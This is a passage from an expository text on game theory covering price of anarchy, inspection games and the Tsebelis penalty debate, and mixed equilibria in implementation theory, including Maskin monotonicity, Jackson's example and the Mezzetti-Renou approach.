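Mixing also causes collisions. Suppose two users each have a job of size 1 and choose one of two identical machines to run it. Each user wants to minimize the expected load on the machine they choose. In the symmetric equilibrium of this anti-coordination game, each user picks either machine with probability 1/2, so they pick the same one half the time. The maximum load is 2 when they collide and 1 when they don't, so it averages 1.5. A dispatcher who sent the jobs to different machines would keep it at 1.

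The price of anarchy is the cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable cost, which makes it 3/2 in this example. In *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) use it to measure how much a system loses because nobody coordinates its users. They prove that with two identical machines the ratio never exceeds 3/2, whatever the number and sizes of the jobs. They introduced the ratio in a 1999 conference paper as the "coordination ratio", and the present name dates from 2001.

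With more machines the ratio can be higher. Suppose there are m machines and m jobs of size 1. If everyone else chooses at random, every machine has the same expected load, so choosing at random is a best reply. A dispatcher could always keep the load on the busiest machine at 1. When everyone chooses at random, its expected load is 1.5 with two machines, about 1.89 with three, 2.13 with four and 2.75 with ten, and it grows roughly like log m / log log m, very slowly but without limit. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou showed in 1999 that the price of anarchy grows at least this fast, and by 2002 other researchers had proved that it grows no faster.

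Individual users don't experience this growth. A user picks the machine with the lowest expected cost, which can't exceed the average over all m machines. For a job of size w, that average is

(total size of all jobs) / m + w(m − 1)/m.

Even a perfect dispatcher can't get the busiest machine's load below the total load divided by the number of machines, m, or below the size of the largest job. Each user's expected delay is therefore at most 2 − 1/m times the optimum. But a designer who has to wait for the last machine to finish cares about the busiest one, whose load has no such limit.

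The ratio can be higher when machines run at different speeds. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou construct an example with two machines and two jobs in which it reaches the golden ratio, about 1.618. One machine is 1.618 times as fast as the other, and one job is larger than the other by the same factor. If the fast machine is even faster, the users in this example stop mixing and the loss disappears.

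The equilibrium with the most mixing is not always the worst. In *On the Structure and Complexity of Worst-Case Equilibria*, Fischer and Vöcking give a counterexample to other researchers' conjecture that expected load is greatest in the fully mixed equilibrium, where every user puts some probability on every machine. They also show that this equilibrium can't be used to approximate the price of anarchy within a reasonable factor. A designer who checks only this equilibrium may therefore badly underestimate the possible loss.

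The price of anarchy also describes only what happens in equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou acknowledge that players may find it hard to reach an equilibrium without coordination, and a system whose users are still adapting may do better or worse than the bound.

### A reward that lowers the equilibrium frequency

In the stag hunt, two hunters each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. Each gets 4 if they hunt the stag together, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does.

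| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the two-action formula, a = 4, b = 0 and c = d = 3. This is a coordination game, and in its mixed equilibrium each hunter hunts the stag with probability 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75.

Suppose a designer wants more stag hunting and raises the payoff from a joint hunt to 6. The equilibrium probability of hunting stag falls to 3/(3 + 3) = 0.5, and the chance that both hunt stag falls from 9/16 to 1/4. The hunters don't gain from the bonus either, because hunting hare still earns 3 and hunting stag has the same expected payoff in equilibrium.

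Cancelling the reward for this reason would be a mistake, because the mixed equilibrium is as fragile here as it is for the pedestrians who toss coins. Hunting the stag is better if the other hunter does so with a probability above 0.75, and hunting the hare is better if the probability is lower. The mixed equilibrium is therefore the border between two basins of attraction. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which players who keep moving towards the better action reach a particular equilibrium.

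Before the reward, more than three-quarters of the population must hunt stag, or everyone will drift towards hunting hare. After the reward, just over half is enough. If 60% hunt stag, the population would have ended up all hunting hare for a payoff of 3 without the reward, but with it they all end up hunting stag for a payoff of 6. The lower equilibrium probability means that cooperation has become easier to reach.

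The border is at 3/a, so each further increase in the reward moves it less. To bring the border down to 0.1, a bonus would have to raise the payoff from a joint hunt to 30. If a lone stag hunter instead receives insurance of 2 rather than 0, the border also moves to 0.5, with the joint payoff still at 4. Insurance can be cheaper because nobody claims it once everybody hunts stag, whereas the designer has to pay the bonus after every successful hunt.

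In anti-coordination games, by contrast, incentives work at the mixed equilibrium itself. In another of Osborne's exercises, two drivers approach a crossing from different directions, and each can stop or continue. Suppose both get 1 if both stop and 0 if both continue. If only one stops, that driver gets 1/2 and the other gets 2. At the mixed equilibrium, each driver stops with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3.

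Suppose drivers learn to feel guilty about continuing, which lowers their payoff from continuing by 1/4 whatever the other driver does. They now stop with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3, and the share of encounters in which neither stops falls from 4/9 to 1/4. Their expected payoff rises to 3/4, even after subtracting the guilt. A driver who stops feels no guilt and benefits because the other driver stops more often. In equilibrium, drivers are indifferent between stopping and continuing, so those who continue have the same expected payoff.

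### Fines and inspections

Most fines depend on somebody catching the violator, so that person's incentives matter too. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes an inspection game with two players. One can break a rule for a gain of g and pays a fine of f if caught. The other can inspect at a cost of k and receives a reward of r for catching a violation. The fine exceeds the gain, and the reward exceeds the cost of inspecting.

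| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | g − f, r − k | g, 0 |
| Comply | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If the inspector always inspects, the other player complies, so inspecting wastes money. Without inspections, the other player violates the rule, which makes inspecting worthwhile.

Let s be the probability of a violation. Inspecting earns sr − k on average and not inspecting earns 0, so the inspector is indifferent when s = k/r. If the inspector inspects with probability x, violating earns g − xf and complying earns 0, so the other player is indifferent when x = g/f. The game's only equilibrium therefore has

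violation rate = k/r, inspection rate = g/f.

The fine does not appear in the violation rate. In Rauhut and Junker's experiment, the gain is 5, the cost of inspecting is 5 and the reward is 10, so theory predicts that half the players will break the rule. Raising the fine from 6 to 25 leaves that rate at 50% but reduces the inspection rate from 83% to 20%. The chance that a violation occurs and goes undetected rises from 1/12 to 2/5. (When Rauhut and Junker tested this on people, the harsher punishment reduced both violations and inspections.)

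Tsebelis (1989) made this argument about police and speeding drivers in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*. A higher fine may well reduce speeding at first. Patrols then catch fewer people, so the police cut back, and speeding returns to its old rate. According to Tsebelis, analysts miss this because they treat the police like the weather, as something drivers can't affect, when the police actually have less reason to patrol if more drivers obey the limit. He calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

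He extends the argument to rewards for good behaviour. If welfare payments make an honest life more attractive, the police can patrol less before crime becomes worthwhile again, so enforcement falls and crime stays the same. He applies the same reasoning to regulated industries, international sanctions and managers who supervise subordinates. Managers may still want heavy penalties, but only because these let them monitor less. A designer who wants fewer violations should change the monitor's payoffs. In the numerical example, reducing the cost of an inspection from 5 to 2 lowers the violation rate from 50% to 20%.

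Osborne finds a similar effect in a game between repair shops and their customers. A shop can describe a minor fault as a major one, and customers can accept or reject advice to have a major repair. If major repairs are expensive enough, both sides mix, and customers accept the advice with a probability equal to a shop's profit from an honest repair divided by its profit from a dishonest one. If the government makes cheating less profitable, for example by requiring shops to hand over the replaced parts, customers accept the advice more often, but shops are no more honest.

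If an honest repair earns 100 and the rule cuts the profit from a dishonest one from 200 to 125, customers accept the shop's advice 80% of the time instead of 50%. Shops lie as often as before, so 60% more customers pay for repairs they don't need. Customers are no worse off on average, because fewer of them turn down repairs they do need, but a regulator would count more cases of fraud.

### How far the result reaches

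Tsebelis's claim that penalties don't affect crime drew a long series of replies. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, argue that even when both sides move simultaneously, the claim holds only for small changes in payoffs and only if the players choose from a discrete set of policies. In the inspection game, for example, if the fine is less than the gain of 5, violating is worthwhile even when inspection is certain, so everyone does it. Raising the fine from 4 to 6 cuts the violation rate from 100% to 50%, but further increases have no effect.

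Now let the inspector choose how thoroughly to inspect rather than simply whether to do so. Suppose that detecting violations with probability x costs 5x², so that certain detection still costs 5 but each extra bit of thoroughness costs more than the last. The inspector earns 10sx − 5x², which is highest when x = s. The other player is still indifferent when x = 5/f. Together these conditions give

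violation rate = inspection rate = 5/f.

Raising the fine from 6 to 25 now reduces both rates from 83% to 20%. The paradox therefore depends on the tenth inspection costing as much as the first. This is a strong assumption, because a real inspectorate would normally start with the cheapest and most promising cases.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also argue that the claim fails if the policy-maker moves first. If the fine is 25 and the inspectorate announces an inspection rate of 21% and keeps to it, violating is worth 5 − 0.21 × 25 = −0.25, so nobody violates. Tsebelis had considered police who choose their rate with the public's reaction in mind, and argued that any rate high enough to stop all violations would not last, because the police would then want to inspect less. That is true if the police can change the rate whenever they like, but not if they are bound to it.

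An inspector rewarded only for catching violators would not want to make such a commitment, since it would leave nobody to catch. Someone who cares about the violations themselves would have to set the rate. Tullock (1995), in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, makes the related objection that Tsebelis's argument requires the police to undermine the legislature for their own ends, which they could do only if they had no supervisors, and they do have them.

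Other critics questioned the form of the game. Bianco argues in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), a published exchange, that a model should reflect the fact that the police and the public meet repeatedly. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in a paper also titled *Crime and Punishment*, accept Tsebelis's criticism of analysts who ignore the opponent. But they show that his result holds only in some games, depending on how a player's payoffs are linked to those of others in the same position.

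Tsebelis defends the result by deriving it from different assumptions. His original article argues that the same rates emerge if each side is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs, or if each switches to whichever action has been giving it a higher payoff. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis 1993) reaches the same conclusion with uncertainty on both sides and, in a separate model, with many possible strategies. These replies show that the result doesn't depend on perfect information or on having only two actions, but they don't address the objections about commitment or rising inspection costs.

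He also makes a mistake in his original argument for games with many actions, where he claims that a two-player game without a pure equilibrium has exactly one mixed equilibrium. As a counterexample, suppose two players each choose the left or right table and one side of a coin. If they choose the same table, they play Matching Pennies, and if they choose different tables, both lose 10. This game has no pure equilibrium, but it has a mixed equilibrium at each table, in which both players always choose that table and toss their coins. So even if a change in penalties leaves a player's behaviour unchanged within one equilibrium, it might lead the players to a different one.

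Empirical evidence does not settle the matter. Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that harsher penalties deter crime, and he counts this as indirect support. Rauhut and Junker cite a 2003 review that reached a similar conclusion, but also several field studies that did find a deterrent effect. A weak effect could also have other explanations, such as offenders not knowing the penalties or giving little thought to being caught. A better test would be whether inspections fall when fines rise, as the theory predicts, because offenders' ignorance of the penalties would give no reason to expect this.

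### Whose payoffs set the mix

In a two-player game, a player's equilibrium mixture leaves the *other* player indifferent, so it depends on the other player's payoffs. A small change in one player's payoffs therefore changes the opponent's mixture, as long as each player keeps mixing over the same actions as before.

This is hard to see in a symmetric game, because both players have the same payoff table, so a designer who changes one player's payoffs also changes the other's. Suppose the water authority charges both farms a fee of 1/2 for drawing heavily. If the neighbour is moderate with probability q, moderation earns 2 + 4q and heavy drawing earns 7q − 1/2. These are equal at q = 5/6, up from 2/3 without the fee. The well now runs dry one time in 36 instead of one in nine, and each farm appears to have responded to its own fee.

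If only one farm pays the fee, its neighbour is more likely to be moderate in the new mixed equilibrium, while the paying farm is no more likely to be moderate than before. The neighbour must now be moderate with probability 5/6 to keep the paying farm indifferent. The neighbour's payoffs haven't changed, so the paying farm must still be moderate with probability 2/3 to keep the neighbour indifferent.

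That equilibrium is a less convincing prediction than the one with two fees, because charging only one farm makes the farms different. They may well settle on the pure equilibrium in which the farm that pays draws moderately and its neighbour draws heavily. The fee would then have worked by giving the farms a way to settle which of them takes which role.

The two-action formula shows which way a symmetric incentive pushes. If both players receive a bonus of t whenever they choose A, the equilibrium probability of A becomes

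p* = (d − b − t) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

In an anti-coordination game, the denominator is negative, so the bonus raises p*. The bonus makes A more attractive, and because A does worse against itself, the opponent must choose A more often to restore indifference. In a coordination game, the denominator is positive and the bonus lowers p*, because A does better against itself and the opponent must choose it less often. The stag hunt is an example of a coordination game, although there the designer pays the bonus only when both hunters choose the stag.

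The inspection game is not symmetric, because the two players have different actions. It can be made symmetric by assigning the roles with a coin toss. Before the toss, each player decides whether to violate if they become the potential violator and whether to inspect if they become the inspector. Both players have the same four plans, and each player's expected payoff is the average over the two roles. In a symmetric equilibrium, both players plan to violate with probability k/r and to inspect with probability g/f.

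Both players now face the same fine, but raising it still doesn't reduce violations. The fine affects a player only as a potential violator, so raising it changes how often the opponent must inspect to keep that player indifferent. At the crossing, however, both drivers choose between the same two actions at the same moment, so each must stop more often to keep the other indifferent.

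## When a mechanism that looks correct has an unwanted mixed equilibrium

Changing a fine or a reward leaves most of a game as it was. In implementation theory, a branch of economics, the designer writes all the rules, and economists study which goals some set of rules can guarantee. Even then, a designer can choose a mechanism that passes the usual checks but has a mixed equilibrium that never produces the outcome the designer wanted.

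In this theory, the players know the state of preferences but the designer does not. The same messages lead to the same outcomes in every state, but the players' preferences over those outcomes vary by state, so each state produces a different game. Full implementation requires every equilibrium of each game to give the outcome the designer wants in that state. By the usual definition, each game must also have at least one pure equilibrium.

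It is much easier to make the wanted outcome an equilibrium than to make it the only one. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) describes a mechanism for three or more players in which everybody reports the state. The designer implements the outcome intended for the reported state and ignores a single dissenter. Because nobody can change the outcome alone, it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly, but also for everyone to report the same false state.

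### Maskin's theorem

In a paper that circulated from 1977 and was published in 1999, Eric Maskin worked out which targets a designer can fully implement. His main condition is now called Maskin monotonicity. Suppose a target names outcome a in one state, and in a second state no player has come to prefer another outcome to a. A monotonic target must then name a in the second state too.

This condition is necessary because, if a mechanism fully implements the target, some combination of messages is an equilibrium in the first state and gives a. In that state, no player prefers another outcome to a if they could reach it by changing only their own message. In the second state, a has not fallen below any of these outcomes in any player's ranking, so the same messages are still an equilibrium. Every equilibrium in the second state gives the wanted outcome, so that outcome must be a.

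Sensible targets can fail this test. Suppose three committee members elect one of four candidates by the Borda count, which gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to fourth place. One member ranks the candidates P, R, S, Q, and the other two rank them Q, P, R, S. P wins by 10 points to Q's 9. If the first member moves Q up to second place, Q wins with 11 points, although no member has moved any candidate above P. If both sets of rankings are possible, no mechanism can fully implement the Borda count, because an equilibrium that elects P under the first set is still an equilibrium under the second, where Q should win.

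Monotonicity becomes more demanding as the number of states the designer has to allow for grows. Maskin and Sjostrom report that if the players may have any strict ranking of the outcomes, and each of at least three outcomes is the target in some state, only a dictatorial target is monotonic, meaning one that always gives the same player their favourite outcome.

Monotonicity is also sufficient if there are at least three players and the target satisfies a second condition, no veto power, under which an outcome must be a wanted one if all the players, or all but one, rank it first. The Borda count fails this condition too, since P won the first election although two of the three members ranked Q first. No veto power holds automatically when the players are dividing goods that each wants for themselves, because no two of them share a favourite outcome.

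Maskin's proof builds a mechanism that works for any such target. Each of the n players announces a state, an outcome and a whole number from 1 to n. There are three rules:

1. If all announce the same state and the outcome wanted in it, they get that outcome.
2. If exactly one player dissents, the dissenter gets the outcome they announced, but only if they would rank it no higher than the agreed outcome in the state that the others announced. Otherwise the agreed outcome stands.
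3. In all other cases, the sum of the numbers picks the player whose announced outcome is carried out, by its remainder after division by n.

Suppose the players are in a pure equilibrium. If their announcements disagree, all of them except perhaps one could have got their favourite outcome by changing their announcement so that the third rule lets them choose. None of them gains by doing so, so the outcome is already their favourite, and by no veto power it is one the designer wants. If they all announce the same false state, each player could have got any outcome they would rank no higher than the agreed one in that state. Because this is an equilibrium, no player prefers any of those outcomes in the true state either. Every outcome a player would rank no higher than the agreed one in the false state is therefore still ranked no higher in the true state, so by monotonicity the designer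 wants the agreed outcome in the true state too.

This argument covers only pure equilibria. To seize the choice under the third rule, a player has to know that the others disagree. If the others randomise, they may sometimes all agree, and a player who sends the same message is then a lone dissenter who has asked for too much. As Maskin and Sjostrom explain, the player may therefore prefer a more modest message, and the mechanism can then have mixed equilibria with unwanted outcomes. They add that most of the literature checks only pure equilibria.

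### Jackson's example

An example in Jackson's *Implementation in Undominated Strategies* (1992) shows how much this omission can matter. *Compellingness in Nash Implementation* (Chatterji, Kunimoto and Ramos, 2022) restates the example and builds on it. The example has two players, four outcomes and two states.

| | Player 1's ranking | Player 2's ranking | Wanted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | a, b, then c and d tied | a, b, d, c | a |
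| Second state | a, b, then c and d tied | b, a, then c and d tied | c |

The target is monotonic because a falls behind b in player 2's ranking when the state changes from the first to the second, and c falls behind d when it changes back. Maskin's general mechanism needs three players, but Jackson found a small one for two. Each player sends one of three messages. Player 1's message determines the row, and player 2's determines the column.

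| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | c | d | d |
| Message 2 | d | a | b |
| Message 3 | d | b | a |

In the first state, there are two equilibria: both players send message 2, or both send message 3. Each gives a, which both players like best. No other pair of messages is an equilibrium. If the outcome is b, either player can switch messages and get a. If it is c, player 2 can switch and get d. If it is d, the player who sent message 1 can match the other's message and get a.

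In the second state, both players sending message 1 is an equilibrium, because they get c and a player who switches alone gets d, which is no better. If each player sends message 2 or 3, player 1 wants to match the other's message to get a, and player 2 wants to mismatch to get b, so one of them always wants to switch, as in Matching Pennies. If the outcome is d, the player who sent message 1 gains by switching. The only pure equilibrium therefore gives c, so a designer who checks only the pure equilibria will find that the mechanism produces the target outcome in both states.

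To find the mixed equilibrium, suppose each player gets 2 from their favourite outcome, 1 from their second choice, and 0 from c or d. The payoffs in the second state are as follows.

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Message 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Message 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If player 2 sends messages 2 and 3 with probability ½ each, player 1 expects a payoff of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 from either of those messages and 0 from message 1. The same holds for player 2 if player 1 mixes this way, so it is an equilibrium for both to do so. Outcomes a and b then each occur half the time, and c, the outcome the designer wanted, never occurs.

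Both players prefer this to c whether the result is a or b, because each ranks both above c. Their attitudes to risk therefore don't affect the comparison or, unlike in the well example, the probabilities. A player is indifferent between messages 2 and 3 only if the other sends them equally often, however much more the favourite is worth than the second choice.

The wanted equilibrium, by contrast, requires players to send message 1, which they have little reason to do. Message 1 always earns 0, while messages 2 and 3 earn 0 against message 1 and at least 1 against anything else. Message 1 is therefore weakly dominated, which means that another message never earns less and sometimes earns more. If player 1 sees even a 1% chance that player 2 will send message 2 or 3, either of those messages has a higher expected payoff than message 1, so the second state has no equilibria besides the two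 described.

The first state also has an unwanted mixed equilibrium, in which both players again toss a coin between messages 2 and 3 and get b half the time. But both players want a in that state, so this equilibrium is as fragile as the pedestrians' coin-tossing. In the second state, the players can't escape the mixed equilibrium by settling on one message, because whenever one is content with the outcome, the other wants to switch.

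A designer may reasonably want c even though both players prefer a and b. A regulator, for example, may well be protecting somebody else, and the two firms it regulates will often both dislike what it wants. If only the players' welfare counts, however, c is a poor target.

### No finite mechanism avoids the problem

Jackson showed that every finite mechanism that reaches this target in pure equilibria, not only the one in his table, has a mixed equilibrium in the second state that both players prefer to c.

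In any such mechanism, some pair of messages must lead to a, or the mechanism would fail in the first state. Suppose we delete every message that leads only to c or d, whatever the other player sends. By Nash's theorem, the smaller game that remains has an equilibrium in the second state. Each remaining message leads to a or b against at least one of the other player's remaining messages. So whatever one player does, the other has a reply that gives some chance of a or b, and in equilibrium both players expect a higher payoff than c gives.

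Restoring the deleted messages gives nobody a reason to switch, because those messages lead only to c and d. The equilibrium of the smaller game is therefore also an equilibrium of the whole mechanism. It must be mixed, because every pure equilibrium gives c. This argument works only for finite mechanisms, because Nash's theorem does not apply otherwise.

The argument also uses the tie between c and d. Chatterji and colleagues show that if both players strictly prefer c to d in the second state, a suitable finite mechanism can rule out any mixed equilibrium that they prefer to c. But the standard two-player construction, by John Moore and Rafael Repullo, still fails in a finite version. Each player reports a state and names an outcome and a number, 0, 1 or 2. If the reported states agree, the players get the target for that state. If the states differ and either number is 0, the outcome is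 d. If the states differ and neither number is 0, the players get player 2's named outcome when the numbers match and player 1's when they don't.

Suppose the second state is true. Player 1 falsely reports the first state and names a, while player 2 reports truthfully and names b. Each picks 1 or 2 by tossing a coin, so outcomes a and b are equally likely. If player 1 reports truthfully instead, the outcome is c, which is worse for player 1. If player 2 also reports the first state, the outcome is a, which player 2 likes less than an even chance of a or b. Neither can do better by choosing another number or naming another outcome, so these strategies form an equilibrium in which player 1 lies.

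Chatterji and colleagues extend the example to three players and four states. They choose the preferences so that the designer can't ignore one player and use a two-player mechanism. In their second state, players 1 and 3 rank a first and b second, player 2 ranks b first and a second, and all three rank c and d tied for last. The target is c. This violates the no-veto-power condition, since two of the three players rank a first. But the condition is only sufficient, not necessary, and they find a mechanism that reaches the target in pure equilibria in all four states.

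Each player in this mechanism picks 0, 1 or 2. If players 1 and 2 each toss a coin to choose between 0 and 1, and player 3 tosses one to choose between 1 and 2, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Outcomes a and b are again equally likely, and all three players prefer this lottery to c.

Chatterji and colleagues state that every finite mechanism for the three-player target has the same defect, but their proof is less secure than the argument for two players. The proof sets aside the messages that lead to c or d and applies Nash's theorem to the rest. With three players, a single message may lead to a or b when combined with some of the other players' messages and to c or d when combined with others, and the proof doesn't cover such messages. One of player 2's messages in their own mechanism is an example.

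### Should a designer worry about mixed equilibria?

One practical reason for leaving mixed equilibria aside is that they generally depend on how strongly the players prefer one outcome to another, which a designer is unlikely to know. To find a mechanism's pure equilibria, a designer needs to know only how the players rank the outcomes in each state. In Jackson's example, however, the mixed equilibrium is also the same for any payoffs that fit the rankings.

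Mezzetti and Renou (2010), in *Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, suspect that the reason is instead theorists' unease with the idea that people randomise on purpose. They reply that players need not randomise, because a mixed strategy can also describe what the other players believe, as Aumann and Brandenburger showed. In Jackson's second state, player 1 may pick message 2, and the mixture then describes player 2's uncertainty about that choice. Harsanyi's purification supports the same reply. Mezzetti and Renou consider purification especially relevant here because implementation theory assumes that the players know each other's preferences exactly, which is at best a simplification.

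Small private differences in taste can eliminate Jackson's wanted equilibrium but leave the mixed one. Suppose that in the second state each player has a 10% chance of slightly preferring d to c, and only that player knows which they prefer. A player who prefers d and expects the other to send message 1 will send message 2 or 3 to get d. A player who prefers c then faces at least a 10% chance that the other will send message 2 or 3. With the payoffs above, sending message 2 or 3 in response earns at least 0.1 on average, which is more than message 1 earns if the player only slightly prefers c to d. So these players abandon message 1 too, and only the mixing over messages 2 and 3 survives.

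Mezzetti and Renou also cite a 2003 survey of experiments by the economist Colin Camerer as evidence that mixed equilibria predict behaviour well in some classes of games, including coordination games and Chicken. In some states, a mechanism can create one of these games, so a designer who ignores mixed equilibria may mispredict how people will behave.

None of this shows that players would choose the mixed equilibrium over the pure one when a game has both. Jackson, like Chatterji and colleagues, relies on the players' shared interest to support that claim. If both players prefer the mixed equilibrium to c, it is hard to see why they would confine themselves to pure strategies and accept c. Chatterji and colleagues call a mixed equilibrium compelling if every player does at least as well in it as in any pure equilibrium and at least one does better. They recommend that designers take compelling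 equilibria seriously and disregard other mixed ones.

People do not always act on a shared interest. In the stag hunt, both hunters prefer to catch the stag, but each may hunt hare for fear of being left alone with nothing. In Jackson's example, a player who gives up message 1 takes no such risk, because the worst that can happen is d instead of c, and the player is indifferent between the two. The players therefore have reason to move away from the target out of both shared interest and caution.

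The outcome is a or b whenever both players avoid message 1, even if they don't mix in the equilibrium proportions. They could be tossing coins, trying to outguess each other or following some habit. So even a designer who doubts that people ever play mixed equilibria has little reason to expect c.

The test that Chatterji and colleagues propose seems too lenient for symmetric games. At the well, each pure equilibrium gives one of the farms more than it gets from mixing, so the mixed equilibrium does not count as compelling. A designer who ignored it for that reason would miss the only equilibrium in which the well sometimes runs dry. It is also the most likely equilibrium when nothing distinguishes the farms.

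## How mechanism designers remove or accept mixed equilibria

A designer who finds an unwanted mixed equilibrium can change the rules to eliminate it, or relax the goal so that it no longer counts as a failure. Economists have tried both, and each has drawbacks, such as fines, reliance on a trusted go-between or an occasional wrong outcome.

### Integer games

The oldest remedy rules out the unwanted equilibrium. In an integer game, each player names a whole number, and whoever names the highest chooses the outcome. Suppose two players have different favourite outcomes. Each can make their chance of losing as small as they like by naming a high enough number, even if the other picks numbers at random. In an equilibrium, both would therefore have to get their own favourite for certain, which is impossible. So the game has no equilibrium, pure or mixed. Nash's theorem doesn't apply because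 players can choose from infinitely many numbers.

Designers make this game apply when players send unwanted combinations of messages. In a version by Mezzetti and Renou, players who all send the same message get the outcome intended for the state they report. If only one player sends a different message, that player has limited influence on the outcome. In all other cases, the player who sends the highest number chooses. If players sent conflicting messages with positive probability in a supposed equilibrium, one of them could gain by sending much higher numbers, unless nearly everyone was already getting their favourite outcome. Mezzetti and Renou based this version on a mechanism in the appendix of Maskin's 1999 paper. The appendix mechanism deals with unwanted mixed equilibria, unlike the one in the main text.

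Jackson objected to such "tail-chasing" constructions in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*. Assuming only that players avoid weakly dominated messages, he showed that designers who may use any mechanism can reach any target, as long as preferences satisfy a basic condition. Without integer games and similar devices, they can reach a target that specifies a single outcome only if it is strategy-proof, meaning that no player ever gains by misreporting their preferences. The general result therefore depends largely on games in which nobody has a best move.

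Equilibrium analysis also can't be used to predict what people would do if they had to play an integer game, even though each would have to name some number and one of them would win. Any real version would limit how large the number could be, which brings equilibrium back. If two players can name at most one million and a coin toss settles ties, both naming one million is an equilibrium, and each player's favourite occurs half the time. Economists study a finite version called a modulo game, in which players name numbers from a limited range and the sum determines the winner, but it can also have unwanted mixed equilibria.

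### Accepting the mixture

A designer who would accept several outcomes may not need to remove mixed equilibria. Under Maskin's definition, each acceptable outcome must result from some pure equilibrium. Mezzetti and Renou require only that each acceptable outcome occur with positive probability in some equilibrium, and that no equilibrium ever produce an unacceptable one.

Their example has two players, two states and four outcomes.

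| | Player 1's ranking | Player 2's ranking | Acceptable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | b, a, c, d | c, a, b, d | a |
| Second state | a, d, c, b | c, d, a, b | a, b, c, d |

Each player sends one of two messages. Player 1's message determines the row, and player 2's determines the column.

| | Message 1 | Message 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | a | b |
| Message 2 | d | c |

In the first state, message 1 is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, because player 1 prefers a to d and b to c. Player 2 prefers a to b, so player 2 also sends message 1. The only equilibrium gives the outcome a, which is what the designer wants.

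For the second state, suppose each player's payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 in order of preference.

| | Message 1 | Message 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Message 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

Both players sending message 1 is an equilibrium, and so is both sending message 2. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which player 1 sends message 1 with probability p and player 2 sends it with probability q. Player 1 is indifferent between the messages when 3q = 2q + (1 − q), so q = 1/2. Player 2 is indifferent when p + 2(1 − p) = 3(1 − p), so p = 1/2. Each of the four outcomes then occurs a quarter of the time.

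If all four outcomes are acceptable, the mixed equilibrium is a success, and the mechanism depends on it because no pure equilibrium gives b or d. If only a and c were acceptable, the same play would fail half the time. Swapping the labels of player 2's messages turns the game into a symmetric anti-coordination game like the well, where the mixed equilibrium is the only one that treats the players alike.

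All four outcomes remain possible under any payoffs that fit the rankings, but their probabilities can change greatly. If a is worth 10 to player 1 instead of 3, q falls to 1/9. Outcome a then occurs with probability 1/18, and b, which both players rank last, occurs with probability 4/9. This still counts as a success under Mezzetti and Renou's definition, which depends only on which outcomes can occur, not on how often they do. A designer who merely tolerates b would probably not consider it a success.

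The target in this example isn't monotonic in Maskin's sense. Moving from the second state to the first, b rises in both players' rankings, so Maskin's condition would require b to be acceptable in the first state too. Mezzetti and Renou replace it with a weaker condition, set-monotonicity. Suppose that, between two states, no acceptable outcome falls in any player's ranking: whatever was worse than it is still worse, and whatever was no better is still no better. Set-monotonicity then requires all of these outcomes to remain acceptable. (A player who ranks all of them joint first in the new state passes the test automatically.)

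Maskin's condition applies to each outcome separately, whereas set-monotonicity applies only if all the acceptable outcomes keep their places in the players' rankings. In the example, d falls from second to last in player 1's ranking, so set-monotonicity does not apply. The weaker condition is enough because a mixed equilibrium combines several outcomes in one lottery. When one of them becomes less attractive, the lottery can stop being an equilibrium, which removes b as well.

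Set-monotonicity is necessary for this kind of implementation, and sufficient when there are at least three players and no veto power. It allows some important targets that Maskin's condition excludes, such as the set of all efficient outcomes (those from which nobody can gain without somebody losing) when each player always has a single favourite.

Mezzetti and Renou's general proof of sufficiency still uses an integer game, which they acknowledge is not entirely satisfactory, and they offer finite mechanisms only for a narrower class of problems. Their approach also helps little when the designer wants one particular outcome in each state, because set-monotonicity is then the same as Maskin's condition if players have no ties in their rankings.

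It also does not settle what to do with two players. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) cites impossibility theorems by Maskin and by Hurwicz and Schmeidler on fully implementing efficient single-outcome targets for two players. It also cites Vartiainen's result that no efficient bargaining rule that treats both players alike can be fully implemented. A designer who wants two similar players to reach a fair compromise therefore needs another tool.

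### Reports that check each other

Designers can use money to rule out unwanted mixed equilibria. *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) proves that when designers can use lotteries and fine players, a finite mechanism can fully implement a target, with mixed equilibria included, if and only if the target is monotonic. The result holds with as few as two players, and nobody pays anything in equilibrium.

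In Jackson's example, the mechanism is meant to produce outcome a in the first state and c in the second. Player 2 switches to preferring b to a in the second state, but player 1 does not. Each player makes two reports. The first describes only their own preferences, and the second describes everyone's, which here amounts to naming the state.

If both players name the first state, the designer plans to carry out a. Player 2 can challenge this plan by claiming in their first report to prefer b to a, which contradicts the named state. The designer then replaces a with b half the time, because the designer picks one player's second report at random to test against the other's first report, and only player 2 can challenge here. A challenge benefits player 2 only if the named state is false, since player 2 prefers a in the first state.

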